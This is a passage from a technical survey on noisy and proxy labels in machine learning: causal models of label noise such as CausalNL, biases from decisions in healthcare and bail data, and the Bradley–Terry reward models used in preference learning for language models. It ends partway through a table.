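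However, a clinic that had studied the scores might have placed its threshold in the gap. Peters and colleagues say the principle can fail when design or evolution has tuned a system's parts to one another. This may often happen with human categories, since people tend to design them around differences that already exist.

The principle also suggests what will carry over to another hospital. Suppose a certain appearance is three times as common among melanomas as among benign lesions. If 10% of lesions are melanomas, a lesion with this appearance has a 25% chance of being one. At a hospital where 20% are melanomas, the chance is 43%, and we can calculate this without new labels as long as melanomas look the same there. For tumour outlines, the annotators are the mechanism that produces the labels. If one hospital uses senior radiologists and another uses trainees, the same scan may get different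 outlines, and we cannot tell from the scans alone how the outlines differ. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy except calibrating the labels or re-annotating some scans.

The evidence on unlabelled inputs is suggestive but limited. Schölkopf and colleagues reanalysed three earlier studies and proved no theorems. They sorted the datasets by causal direction, a step they describe as subjective for the classification datasets. Semi-supervised methods reduced the error on several datasets in which the class caused some of the inputs or shared a cause with them, but not noticeably on the few causal ones. In the study of regression, which predicts numbers, unlabelled inputs reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.016) and usually made little difference on the nine causal ones (p = 0.65). The first p-value is the smallest this test can produce with seven datasets. A test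 on only nine datasets could easily miss a small benefit, so the second p-value does not show that unlabelled inputs are useless. A later review, *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), mentions similar results for language processing.

Even when the principle holds exactly, unlabelled inputs can reduce errors in a causal task. Peters and colleagues give an example in which exactly one type of input is positive, each type is equally likely to be the positive one, and the program must mark exactly one type as positive. If four types make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the inputs, marking the most common type gives an expected error of 45%, and marking the rarest gives 30%. The program can use unlabelled inputs to find the rarest type and mark it, although they give no information about which type is positive.

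Castro and colleagues conclude that unlabelled scans offer very little hope of fundamentally improving how models outline tumours, though they may make an imperfect model more stable. This follows if the goal is to reproduce the radiologists' outlines, but not if it is to find the tumour's actual edge, because the tumour is a cause of the scan.

### Finding the direction from data

We cannot tell from data on two variables which one causes the other unless we make further assumptions. Peters and colleagues prove that every joint distribution of two real-valued variables fits a structural causal model in either direction. In one of their two models of handwriting, a writer is given a digit label and draws that digit. In the other, the writer chooses a digit, draws it and then records the label. The two models can produce the same drawings and labels, but changing the label changes the drawing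 only in the first.

Restricting the equations can make the direction identifiable. An additive-noise model has the form

effect = f(cause) + noise,

where the noise is independent of the cause. Suppose V is uniformly distributed between 1 and 3, and W = 2V + N, where N is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. At every value of V, the possible values of W span a range of width 1. In the other direction, the width varies. If W is 4, V lies between 1.75 and 2.25, a range of 0.5. If W is 2, V lies between 1 and 1.25, a range of only 0.25. The spread of V depends on W, so V cannot be a function of W plus independent noise. Anyone who knows that the true model has additive noise can conclude that V causes W.

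For linear equations, Peters and colleagues show that both directions fit only when the cause and the noise have normal distributions. For curved functions, their theorem assumes smooth functions and densities and rules out the reverse model except in special cases where the distribution of the cause happens to match the function and the noise. They simulated 200 points from W = V³ + N and tested whether the leftover noise was independent of the supposed cause. They detected no dependence in the true direction (p = 0.76) but rejected independence in the reverse direction (p = 0.004).

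These theorems do not recover a hidden target, because they apply only when both variables are observed. A labelled dataset contains X and S, and we already know the causal direction between them, since the annotator looked at the photograph before labelling it. The theorems also assume that the two variables have no hidden common cause, but with house numbers, Y* is a hidden cause of both the photograph and the label.

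Knowing that Y* causes X would not be enough to identify the target either. The digit on the plate and the weather both cause the photograph, so we can't tell from the arrow alone which of them is the target.

The arrow is more useful when the target has several separate effects. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) points out that a theorem about learning from unlabelled data assumes that the predictors are independent given the class, as they would be if the class were their only common cause. Suppose a house has its number on the gate, the door and the bin. A camera photographs each separately, and an annotator labels only the photograph of the gate. If only the number connects them, the label and the other two photographs are three independent measurements of it. After sorting those two photographs into types, we could apply the result for three doctors. But bad weather could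 spoil all three photographs, and the measurements would then no longer be independent. Most datasets also have only one photograph per item.

### How CausalNL uses the images

Yao and colleagues developed CausalNL for datasets with a single photograph and a single, possibly wrong, label per item. Its graph is

Y* → X ← Z,  X → S,  Y* → S.

Z is a hidden variable for everything else that shapes the photograph, such as lighting, viewpoint and font. The labeller variable H does not appear separately and becomes part of the noise in S. The joint distribution factorises as

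P(X, S, Y*, Z) = P(Y*) · P(Z) · P(X | Y*, Z) · P(S | Y*, X).

The last factor, the labelling channel, can differ from one image to the next. The method is meant to constrain it by modelling how the images arise.

Suppose photographs of 1s and 7s form two distinct groups. Annotators write "1" on 70% of the photographs in group A and on 45% of those in group B. If each group contains a single digit, and annotators are usually right about each digit, then group A must be the 1s, with an error rate of 30%, and group B the 7s, with an error rate of 45%.

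The grouping can correct labels that are usually wrong. Suppose group A includes some photographs of worn plates that annotators label "7" 60% of the time. Going by those labels alone, we would classify the photographs as 7s, but they look like the others in group A, so we would classify them as 1s.

CausalNL looks for such groups with a variational autoencoder, a system of neural networks that compresses data into a few hidden variables and then reconstructs the data from them. It has four parts:

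- a classifier that predicts Y* from the image,
- an encoder that computes Z from the image and the predicted Y*,
- a decoder that reconstructs the image from Y* and Z, and
- a label model that predicts S from the reconstructed image and Y*.

Training maximises a lower bound on the probability of the observed images and labels. The bound is higher when the model reconstructs the images and predicts the recorded labels accurately, and when the hidden variables stay close to their assumed distributions. CausalNL assumes that every class is equally common and that Z has a standard normal distribution. After training, only the classifier is needed.

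The classifier does not use the label, even during training. This assumes that the label adds no information about the target beyond what the image provides. Yao and colleagues consider the resulting error small because the images contain enough information to predict the true class.

The method relies on photographs varying in far fewer ways than their number of pixels would allow. An image in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of ten kinds of objects, consists of 3,072 numbers, but Z has only 25, so the decoder also needs useful information about the image from Y*. Since Y* can take only ten values, each value tends to represent a group of similar images.

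Yao and colleagues demonstrate this with points that form two crescents, one for each class, with 45% of the labels wrong. They let Z be a single number, so each class has to lie along a curve. CausalNL recovered the two classes, but two earlier methods did not.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the points alone may reveal the two crescents, but not which class each one represents. To match each crescent to a class, they use an existing technique called co-teaching, which trains two copies of the networks together. Each copy selects the examples whose labels it can fit most easily, and the other copy learns from them. The idea is that networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual mistakes, so labels that are easy to fit are more likely to be correct.

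Yao and colleagues leave an identifiability theorem to future work, and their graph cannot provide one without further restrictions. Suppose half the photographs of each digit show a plate in sunlight and half show one at dusk. In a rival model, Y* is the lighting and the digit is part of Z. This model can generate the same images, and it can also generate the same labels because the channel may depend on the image in any way, including P(S | Y*, X) = P(S | X). The two models are therefore observationally equivalent, even though the target is the digit in one and the lighting in the other.

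Any identification must therefore come from the limit on Z, the design of the networks and the labels that co-teaching selects as reliable. The limit on Z favours whichever grouping makes the images easiest to reconstruct, which could be a grouping by lighting.

### Accuracy with synthetic and real errors

In most of their tests, Yao and colleagues took datasets with reliable labels and added errors with a program that made some images more likely to be mislabelled than others. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each method classified correctly.

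| Method | 20% wrong labels | 45% wrong labels | 50% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.81 | 51.72 | 39.42 |
| Forward correction | 74.64 | 48.81 | 46.27 |
| Co-teaching alone | 80.96 | 71.60 | 45.92 |
| MentorNet | 81.03 | 66.18 | 47.89 |
| Decoupling | 78.71 | 58.61 | 50.43 |
| CausalNL | 81.47 | 78.60 | 77.39 |

MentorNet, like co-teaching, trains on examples that are easy to fit, and Decoupling trains two networks on the images they disagree about. When 20% of the labels were wrong, CausalNL was less than half a percentage point more accurate than MentorNet. At 50%, it was 27 points more accurate than Decoupling, the next best method. Between 45% and 50% wrong labels, the accuracy of co-teaching on its own fell by 26 points, while CausalNL's hardly changed. This may be because, when half the labels are wrong, the most common label is wrong for many images, and only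 their resemblance to other images indicates the right class.

On other datasets, CausalNL's advantage was also largest when many labels were wrong. With 50% wrong labels, it classified 85.41% of the house numbers correctly, compared with 68.95% for the next best method. With 20% wrong labels, MentorNet was slightly ahead.

The gain was much smaller on Clothing1M, the million clothing photographs with naturally noisy labels. CausalNL reached 72.24%, compared with 70.97% for the next best method and 68.88% for ordinary training. Even this advantage is uncertain, because Li and colleagues later listed CausalNL at 68.90% on the same dataset, about the same as ordinary training.

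Yao and colleagues take the results as evidence that Y* causes X in the datasets with synthetic errors. But a model of the images can improve a classifier for other reasons. For instance, it discourages the classifier from memorising individual labels, which could help whether Y* causes X or X causes Y*. The accuracy figures cannot establish the causal direction without a comparison with a version of the method that reverses only that direction.

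### Later causal models

Li and colleagues, who presented their method at a conference in 2025, draw the arrow the other way. They divide the image into two parts. One part, X₁, determines the true class. The other, X₂, is open to disturbances such as shadows and contributes to labelling errors:

X₁ → Y* → S,  X₂ → S.

One method allows a hidden variable to affect both X₂ and the label. On CIFAR-10, it reached 82.94% accuracy with 20% of the labels wrong and 78.37% with 50% wrong, slightly better than CausalNL in both cases. If accuracy were evidence of the arrow's direction, these results would favour X → Y*, the opposite of what Yao and colleagues concluded.

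Li and colleagues also tested a version without X₂, in which errors depend only on the class. With 50% of labels wrong, it still reached 75.59% on CIFAR-10, and on house numbers it did slightly better than the full method (92.91% against 92.57%). Much of the improvement over older methods therefore does not come from modelling how errors vary between images.

Unlike CausalNL, this method has an identification theorem, but its conditions are strong. The causal transition matrix is identifiable if the method recovers X₂ and the target is partly observed. In practice, the observed targets are the labels that co-teaching selects as reliable. If annotators consistently read worn 1s as 7s, a network can easily learn this pattern, and the wrong labels will look reliable.

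The training procedure also seems to conflict with the graph. It penalizes any association between X₁ and the label, but in the graph, X₁ influences the label through the target. Removing the association completely would generally remove the information X₁ contains about the target.

*Rethinking the Value of Labels for Instance-Dependent Label Noise Learning* (Deng, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) keeps the arrow from Y* to X but splits Z into content and style. For a handwritten 7, the content consists of the features that make it a 7, and the style includes the writer's habits. Only the content depends on the true class. The label depends on the image, the content and the style, but has no direct arrow from Y*, because annotators respond to what they perceive in the image.

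Deng and colleagues mainly criticize the distribution that CausalNL gives Z. Hidden variables with the same normal distribution for every class are known to be unidentifiable, so they let the distribution of the content vary with the class. They also argue that labels that are easy to fit are a poor guide when errors depend on the image, because a network can then learn the errors from the image's features. They still use co-teaching, but to estimate the distributions of the hidden variables.

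When researchers have only noisy labels, they can estimate the transition matrix for special images, such as anchor points, and must then extend it to the rest. Earlier methods assume that similar images have similar matrices, which is hard to check. In *Learning the latent causal structure for modeling label noise*, Lin, Yao and Liu (2024) instead learn the causal relations among the hidden variables from the noisy data. They report more accurate transition matrices and better classification, but the data must now also determine the hidden variables and their relations.

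Synthetic errors are a limited test of all these methods, because a program generates them by a rule that people may not follow. CIFAR-10N is a more realistic test, with three new labels from paid online workers for each CIFAR-10 training photograph. Deng and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier ones on CIFAR-10N as well as on Clothing1M. Three labels per photograph could in principle identify a separate transition matrix for each input, but these workers judge from the photograph alone.

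The reference answers for CIFAR-10N are the original CIFAR-10 labels, which also come from people who looked at the photographs. By the editing test of Castro and colleagues, the photograph is a cause of these labels. A method that reproduces them has recovered a more careful human judgement of the photograph. For a blurred photograph, that judgement may differ from what was in front of the camera, so even high accuracy on CIFAR-10N would not show that a method had recovered what was really there.

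## Labels left behind by human decisions

Many of the labels used to train models are records of what happened after someone made a decision, such as a judge releasing a defendant or a hospital giving a patient extra care. Unlike an annotator labelling a photograph, who leaves the photograph unchanged, the person making the decision may change the outcome itself or only the record of it. Sometimes the decision leaves no outcome to record.

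### A graph with a decision in it

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, draw a causal graph for data of this kind. In the letters used here, it has five variables:

- X, the recorded features, such as a patient's medical history.
- H, the context that only the decision-maker sees, such as a test result that arrived a minute ago.
- D, the decision.
- Y*, the target, such as the patient's need for care.
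- S, the recorded proxy that a model learns to predict, such as the cost of that care.

The arrows are

X → D,  H → D,  D → Y*,  D → S,  Y* → S.

Lines without arrowheads connect X and H to Y* and S, because the direction varies from case to case. H is usually related to the target here, unlike in the fact-checking example. A doctor, for example, looks at a test result because it provides information about the patient.

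Guerdan and colleagues identify five sources of bias, which come from different parts of the graph.

| Source of bias | Arrows responsible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | Y* → S | Arrest records miss many crimes |
| Intervention effects | D → Y* and D → S | Tutoring helps a pupil who would have failed to pass |
| Selective labels | D → Y* and D → S, when only one decision leaves a record | Nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan |
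| Selection bias | X → D or H → D | Released defendants have shorter criminal records than detained ones |
| Confounding | H → D, together with H — Y* | Doctors treat patients who look ill in ways the record omits |

All of these except measurement error can occur only if the decision affects the target or the proxy. An annotator's verdict on a comment does not change the comment, so only measurement error applies to ordinary annotation.

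Intervention effects can make a model dangerous even when every record is correct. Suppose a school tutors the pupils it expects to fail, and most of them pass. A model trained on the results will rate such pupils as low risk, and the school might stop tutoring them if it relied on the model. The school instead needs P(Y* | do(D = 0), X), the risk without tutoring. A bank considering a loan needs P(Y* | do(D = 1), X), the risk if it lends. Ordinary training estimates P(S | X), which mixes the outcomes of both decisions.

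### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studies a commercial algorithm that helps US hospitals choose patients for a programme of extra care. The programme is for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicts each patient's total medical costs in the coming year, using the previous year's insurance claims and excluding race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

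The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their costs and health in the following year. The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

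This disparity arises because need and cost are related differently in the two groups. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest barriers to getting care, discrimination and distrust of the health system as possible reasons. Predicting cost better would not remove the disparity, because the problem is in the channel from Y* to S.

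The study's best-known figure is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally healthy. Retraining with a different label had a smaller effect. The table compares the 3% of patients ranked highest by each of three models that differ only in their label.

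| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A label combining health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

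This remedy was available because the hospital already had a more direct measure of health, the count of chronic conditions. That count is still a proxy, because a condition appears in the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the count also understates their need.

Enrolling a patient may also change how cost relates to need. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) reanalysed a synthetic version of the hospital data that the original researchers had released. They treated high cost as the label and a high number of chronic conditions as the target. In the whole population, the cost label missed 38% of high-need patients (ε = 0.38) and wrongly flagged 37% of the others (δ = 0.37). Among the 452 enrolled patients, ε was 0.13 but δ was 0.64. Closer supervision could explain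 this, since it leads to more tests and appointments whatever the patient's need.

Using the wrong pair of rates can give absurd results. Suppose 80% of enrolled patients have high costs. The usual correction estimates that about 70% of them have high needs, (0.80 − 0.64)/0.23, if it uses the rates for enrolled patients, but 172% if it uses the rates for the whole population.

The reanalysis does not prove that enrolment changed the error rates, because doctors did not choose patients at random and those they enrolled may have differed from the others in unrecorded ways. The reanalysis also has little bearing on the racial disparity, because the programme enrolled only about 1% of patients.

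### Outcomes seen only after release

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home before trial. By law, judges are supposed to consider how the defendant would behave if released, such as whether they would miss a court date or, in most states, commit another crime. The records show this only for defendants whom judges released. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) call this the selective labels problem.

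Suppose judges release 60% of defendants and detain the other 40%, and 20% of those released reoffend before trial. These reoffenders make up 12% of all defendants. If judges had released everyone, the reoffending rate would have been 12% if none of the detained defendants reoffended and 52% if all of them did. The data therefore only partially identify this rate, and the range is 40 points wide because judges detained 40% of defendants.

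Assumptions about the detained defendants can narrow the range of possible overall rates. If they are at least as risky on average as the released defendants, the overall rate is at least 20%. If they are also at most twice as risky, the overall rate is at most 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 28%. The records alone cannot confirm either assumption.

The same reasoning applies to quantities other than averages. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives exact ranges for tail risk, the average loss in the worst cases, when past decisions hide some of the outcomes. It also calculates how much each additional outcome would reduce the uncertainty relative to the cost of obtaining it.

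Karthika Mohan and Judea Pearl developed missing-data graphs to determine when the hidden outcomes are recoverable without collecting more of them. These graphs include a variable for whether each value is present in the data. For bail, this variable is D. The label S equals Y* if the judge releases the defendant (D = 1) and is blank otherwise (D = 0). Y* now stands for what the defendant would do if released. Detention hides this but does not change it, so the graph has no arrow from D to Y*:

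X → D,  X — Y*,  D → S,  Y* → S.

Apart from the path through their common effect S, the only path between D and Y* runs through X. Knowing X blocks it, so released and detained defendants with the same features have the same risk, and

P(Y* = 1 | X = x) = P(S = 1 | D = 1, X = x).

Suppose half of all defendants have previous convictions. Judges release 40% of these and 80% of the others, which again averages 60%. Among those released, 30% of defendants with convictions and 15% of those without reoffend. If judges consider nothing else about a defendant, the reoffending rate if everyone were released would be the average of 30% and 15%, or 22.5%. The raw records show 20%, which is too low because people with convictions are under-represented among those released.

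The calculation also requires that judges release some people of every kind. If they detained everyone with a conviction, there would be no outcomes from which to estimate the 30%.

A model that makes the decisions itself can create such gaps. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which the model's score is θx and it accepts anyone whose score is at least zero. Once θ is positive, the model accepts only people with x = 1, all of whom have the outcome y = 1. Retraining on these people alone pushes θ to the largest value allowed, and the developers never see the outcomes of the people it rejected, which might have corrected it.

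Now suppose the judge also notices whose family has come to court, releases those defendants more readily, and is right that they reoffend less. The court doesn't record family attendance, so it is part of H. The path D ← H — Y* stays open because we cannot compare defendants with the same value of H. Two scenarios then fit the records. In one, detained defendants are just as risky as released ones with the same criminal record, and the overall rate is 22.5%. In the other, the judge saw something in every detained defendant that correctly predicted a crime, and the rate is 52%. If clerks recorded family attendance and judges considered nothing else beyond criminal records, the first calculation would work again with attendance added to X.

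*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds a similar division when studying how well algorithms can combine accuracy with fairness. The data give an exact answer if the recorded features account for the selection and everyone has some chance of release, but under some measures of error they give only a range if judges use unrecorded information.

Unrecorded influences can also come from sources other than the judge. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a judge sets bail, the defendant goes home only if they pay it. A defendant's savings therefore affect D. If people without savings are also more likely to miss court, perhaps because they cannot afford the journey, savings confound the data too.

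Unrecorded influences do no harm if they are unrelated to the target. If a judge is stricter before lunch, the hour affects D but is unrelated to Y*, so it does not open a path between the two. Some of what sways judges may be of this kind. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to predict bail judges' decisions and found signs that judges treat noise as if it were information about the defendant.

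### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Differences between judges can provide this kind of variation. Suppose a court assigns cases at random to two judges. The strict one releases 60% of defendants, of whom 20% reoffend. The lenient one releases 80%, of whom 25% reoffend. Of all the strict judge's defendants, 12% are released and reoffend, and 40% stay in jail, so the reoffending rate if everyone were released would be between 12% and 52%. The same calculation for the lenient judge gives a range of 20% to 40%. Random assignment means that both judges see the same mix of people, so the true rate must fall within both ranges, which puts it between 20% and 40%.

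*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) extends this idea to a hypothetical "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. The reoffending rate among the defendants this judge released would almost exactly match the rate among all defendants. Without such a judge, researchers can extrapolate from the judges they have. In the example, the reoffending rate among released defendants rises by 5 percentage points when the release rate rises by 20, and extrapolating linearly to a release rate of 100% gives an overall reoffending rate of 30%.

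A different extrapolation gives an overall rate of 28%. Per 100 defendants, the lenient judge releases 20 more people than the strict one, and 8 more reoffend. The 28% figure assumes that the 20 defendants the lenient judge detains would also include 8 reoffenders. Results from two judges are not enough to determine which extrapolation is right. Results from more judges would help, especially from judges who release almost everyone.

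Arnold and colleagues used this approach to estimate the average risk of misconduct for Black and White defendants in New York City. Judges there released White defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants. In the most conservative estimate, unequal treatment of people with the same potential for misconduct accounted for 4.2 of those points, and differences in risk explained the rest. The researchers could estimate this without knowing what any particular detained defendant would have done if released.

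Records from lenient judges can also be used to compare an algorithm with strict judges. Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced a method for this called contraction, in which the algorithm starts with the people a lenient judge released and detains the riskiest of them. In the example, it would detain 20 of the lenient judge's 80, leaving 60 out of 100, the same as the strict judge. If 11 of those 20 were among the reoffenders, 9 of the remaining 60 reoffended, or 15%, compared with 20% for the strict judge. The records contain the outcomes of all 60 because the lenient judge released them. The method cannot test an algorithm that would release people the lenient judge detained, because the records don't show whether they would have reoffended.

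All these comparisons assume that cases reach judges more or less at random. Arnold and colleagues argue that New York's procedures come close to this for people arrested at the same time and place. The comparisons also assume that a judge affects defendants' behaviour only by releasing or detaining them. A judge who lectures defendants about turning up to court, or who releases them under supervision, might violate this assumption.

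Many studies that use differences between judges add a third assumption, monotonicity, which requires that a lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would. This is doubtful if judges differ in skill as well as leniency. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example in which judges decide whether people were negligent. One judge finds 95% of negligent people and 5% of careful people liable, while another finds 55% and 45%. The first judge finds more people liable overall (59% against 51%) but far fewer careful people.

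The bounds and contraction do not require monotonicity. Neither do Arnold and colleagues' estimates, but differences in skill still make extrapolation harder. If the lenient judge in the bail example was also better at recognising risk, the line through the two judges' results reflects both leniency and skill, and extending it to 100% could be misleading.

### Correcting for decisions and errors together

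Even a recorded outcome can be wrong. In the paper that reanalysed the hospital data, Guerdan and colleagues consider a patient whom a hospital leaves out of a care programme. The patient has a heart attack that nobody diagnoses. With the programme, the patient would have avoided the heart attack but been wrongly diagnosed with one. The hospital's decision changes both the outcome and the kind of error in the record.

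They therefore define a separate target Y*_d and separate error rates ε_d and δ_d for each decision d. If the error rates are known, then

P(Y*_d = 1 | X = x) = [P(S = 1 | D = d, X = x) − δ_d] / (1 − ε_d − δ_d).

This is the correction for a labeller with known error rates, applied separately to the people who received each decision. It needs four assumptions:

- The error rates depend only on the decision and the target, and ε_d + δ_d is less than 1.
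- The record shows the outcome of the decision that the person actually received.
- Among people with the same recorded features, the decision is unrelated to their possible outcomes, both true and recorded.
- Everyone has some chance of receiving each decision.

The third assumption does not hold for the judge who watches for families in court. Guerdan and colleagues consider it the most demanding of their causal assumptions.

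To train a model, they use the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues and weight each person so that the accepted patients resemble the whole population. For example, if the programme accepts half of all patients but only a quarter of those with a certain history, each accepted patient with that history counts twice.

If the error rates are unknown, the method needs two facts about the target for each decision. These can come from anchor points (here, people certain to have the outcome or certain not to) or from the outcome's overall frequency. Suppose doctors diagnose heart attacks in 5% of untreated patients who are known to be at no risk, so δ is 0.05. They diagnose them in 20% of untreated patients overall, but a careful survey puts the true rate at 25%. Then 0.20 = 0.25(1 − ε) + 0.75 × 0.05, and ε is 0.35. (If doctors treat some kinds of patients more than others, both overall rates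 must first be adjusted to the same population.)

The researchers tested the method on 60,000 simulated cases, where they knew what would have happened without treatment. The table shows accuracy when the labels of untreated people had ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.1.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ignores decisions and label errors | 53.0% |
| Uses correct labels but ignores decisions | 61.0% |
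| Accounts for decisions but ignores label errors | 68.2% |
| Corrects for both, with estimated error rates | 66.0% |
| Corrects for both, with the true error rates | 73.4% |
| Learns from the true outcome without treatment | 77.1% |

Correcting for both problems worked best when the error rates were known. With estimated rates, the full correction did slightly worse than ignoring label errors, but this depended on the error rates. When ε was 0.4 and δ was 0, accuracy was 51.4% if label errors were ignored and 69.1% with the full correction using estimated rates. When both rates were 0.2, ignoring label errors was slightly better even than correcting with the true rates, probably because equal error rates do not move the boundary between the classes.

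Researchers added label errors to data from a health insurance lottery in Oregon and a job-training trial, and found that the results depended heavily on the two facts about the target. Methods that assumed some people were certain to have the outcome performed badly. In the Oregon data, even the person at highest risk had a probability of only about 85%. Methods that used the overall frequency and a group at no risk worked well. The researchers could check this because they had the original outcomes, which developers using a proxy would not have.

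### Guesses in place of missing outcomes

In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that standard corrections for selection often fail even if the records contain everything the experts used. They propose using the experts' decisions to fill in missing outcomes in cases where the experts consistently agree. For example, if every judge would detain a certain kind of defendant, the model treats such defendants as if they had reoffended. But if the judges are all wrong about the same people, the model learns their mistake.

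After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a comatose patient they do not expect to recover, and nobody can then find out whether the patient would have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) compares several defensible ways of assigning labels to patients whose potential for recovery is unknown. Models trained on the different labels performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes, but their predictions for the others could differ drastically. Testing on patients with known outcomes therefore does little to show which model is better.

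*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses about what would have happened to patients if doctors had not withdrawn treatment. It evaluates models separately on patients with known outcomes and on those with only guessed outcomes. If the experts are as pessimistic as the doctors who withdrew treatment, a model can score well on the second group and still underestimate how many patients would have recovered.

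## Pairwise preferences used to train language models

When developers collect preferences to train a language model, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. That choice is the label, and nobody records how good either answer was. A judge's decision on bail, by contrast, determines which outcomes the court can record.

### From choices to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) illustrates the usual procedure with an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of answers from several language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer.

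Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model. This is often a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number, the reward, for a prompt and an answer. They then train the answer-writing model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Developers collect choices because most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

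In the letters used here, the input X is the prompt together with the two answers, A and B. The answers have values v(A) and v(B), which nobody observes, and the target is the difference between them, Y* = v(A) − v(B). The label S is 1 if the rater picks A and 0 if the rater picks B. H is the state of the rater. The arrows are

X → v(A),  X → v(B),  v(A) → Y*,  v(B) → Y*,  Y* → S,  H → S,  X → S.

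The last arrow means that an answer's length or tone can sway the rater without making the answer better. If people want different things, H also has arrows to v(A) and v(B).

### What the Bradley–Terry formula identifies

Most reward models assume a formula that Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952:

P(S = 1 | X) = exp(v(A)) / [exp(v(A)) + exp(v(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−Y*)).

If the answers are equally good, raters pick each half the time. If A is better by 1, they pick it 73% of the time, and if it is better by 2, 88% of the time. Inverting the formula gives the difference in value, Y* = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who pick A. The choices therefore identify Y*.

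Pairwise preferences do not identify the values themselves. Adding 5 to both v(A) and v(B) multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(5), which leaves the probability unchanged. The added constant can also vary from prompt to prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that only answers linked by comparisons have comparable values. If people only compare poems with poems and recipes with recipes, a reward of 3 for a poem and 2 for a recipe does not mean that the poem is better.

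The formula describes a labelling channel that developers assume rather than measure. If raters are more decisive than it implies, and pick A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2Y*)), then a 73% share for A means a difference of 0.5, not 1. The formula still ranks the answers correctly in this case, but it may not if raters are biased. Suppose that raters treat every extra hundred words as worth 0.5, although length adds nothing. If A is 200 words longer than B and worse by 0.5, they will pick A 62% of the time, and the formula will put A ahead by 0.5. The formula fits these choices perfectly, because raters would make the same choices if people truly valued length.

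Some violations show up in the data. If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to a third answer C, each difference in value is 1, so the differences add up to 2 and 88% should prefer A to C. No set of values can produce a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes such cycles, which occur because a different quality stands out in each comparison.

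### The choice as an effect of the answers shown

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the prompt and the answers like a drug in a clinical trial, and the choice as the outcome. Each rater has a potential choice for every prompt and pair of answers they might have seen, but the data contain only the choices they actually made. Three assumptions allow us to infer the rest:

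- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the rater would make if given that prompt and those answers.
- No confounding: which prompt and answers a rater gets is unrelated to the rater's potential choices.
- Overlap: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of occurring.

Under these assumptions, P(S = 1 | do(X = x)) equals P(S = 1 | X = x), so the choices in the data show what raters would choose if we assigned them the pair x. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then use the Bradley–Terry formula to infer differences in value from these choices, a step that the three assumptions do not justify.

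Overlap in this form is unrealistic for text, since almost every pair of answers is new. A weaker version assumes that a limited set of features, such as topic, truthfulness and conciseness, captures everything about the texts that affects their value, and that every combination of these features can occur. We can then predict the choice for a new pair from earlier pairs with the same features. We still need consistency and the absence of confounding, and we also have to identify the features.

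The essay *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues that causal inference cannot supply variables such as "helpfulness". People have to define them and check examples by hand before anyone can estimate their effects. This is also true of length, though it seems easier to define. A writer can lengthen an answer by repeating its conclusion or by adding an example, and raters may react differently to each, so "the effect of length" has no single meaning until someone specifies how the text gets longer.

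Features that nearly always occur together cause a further problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took answers scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, and generated choices from a known value equal to a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. They trained reward models on 15,000 pairs of answers, varying how strongly the difference in truthfulness between the two answers was correlated with the difference in instruction-following. The table gives the percentage of choices that the models predicted correctly.

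| Correlation in the training data | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs like the training pairs | 69.3 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
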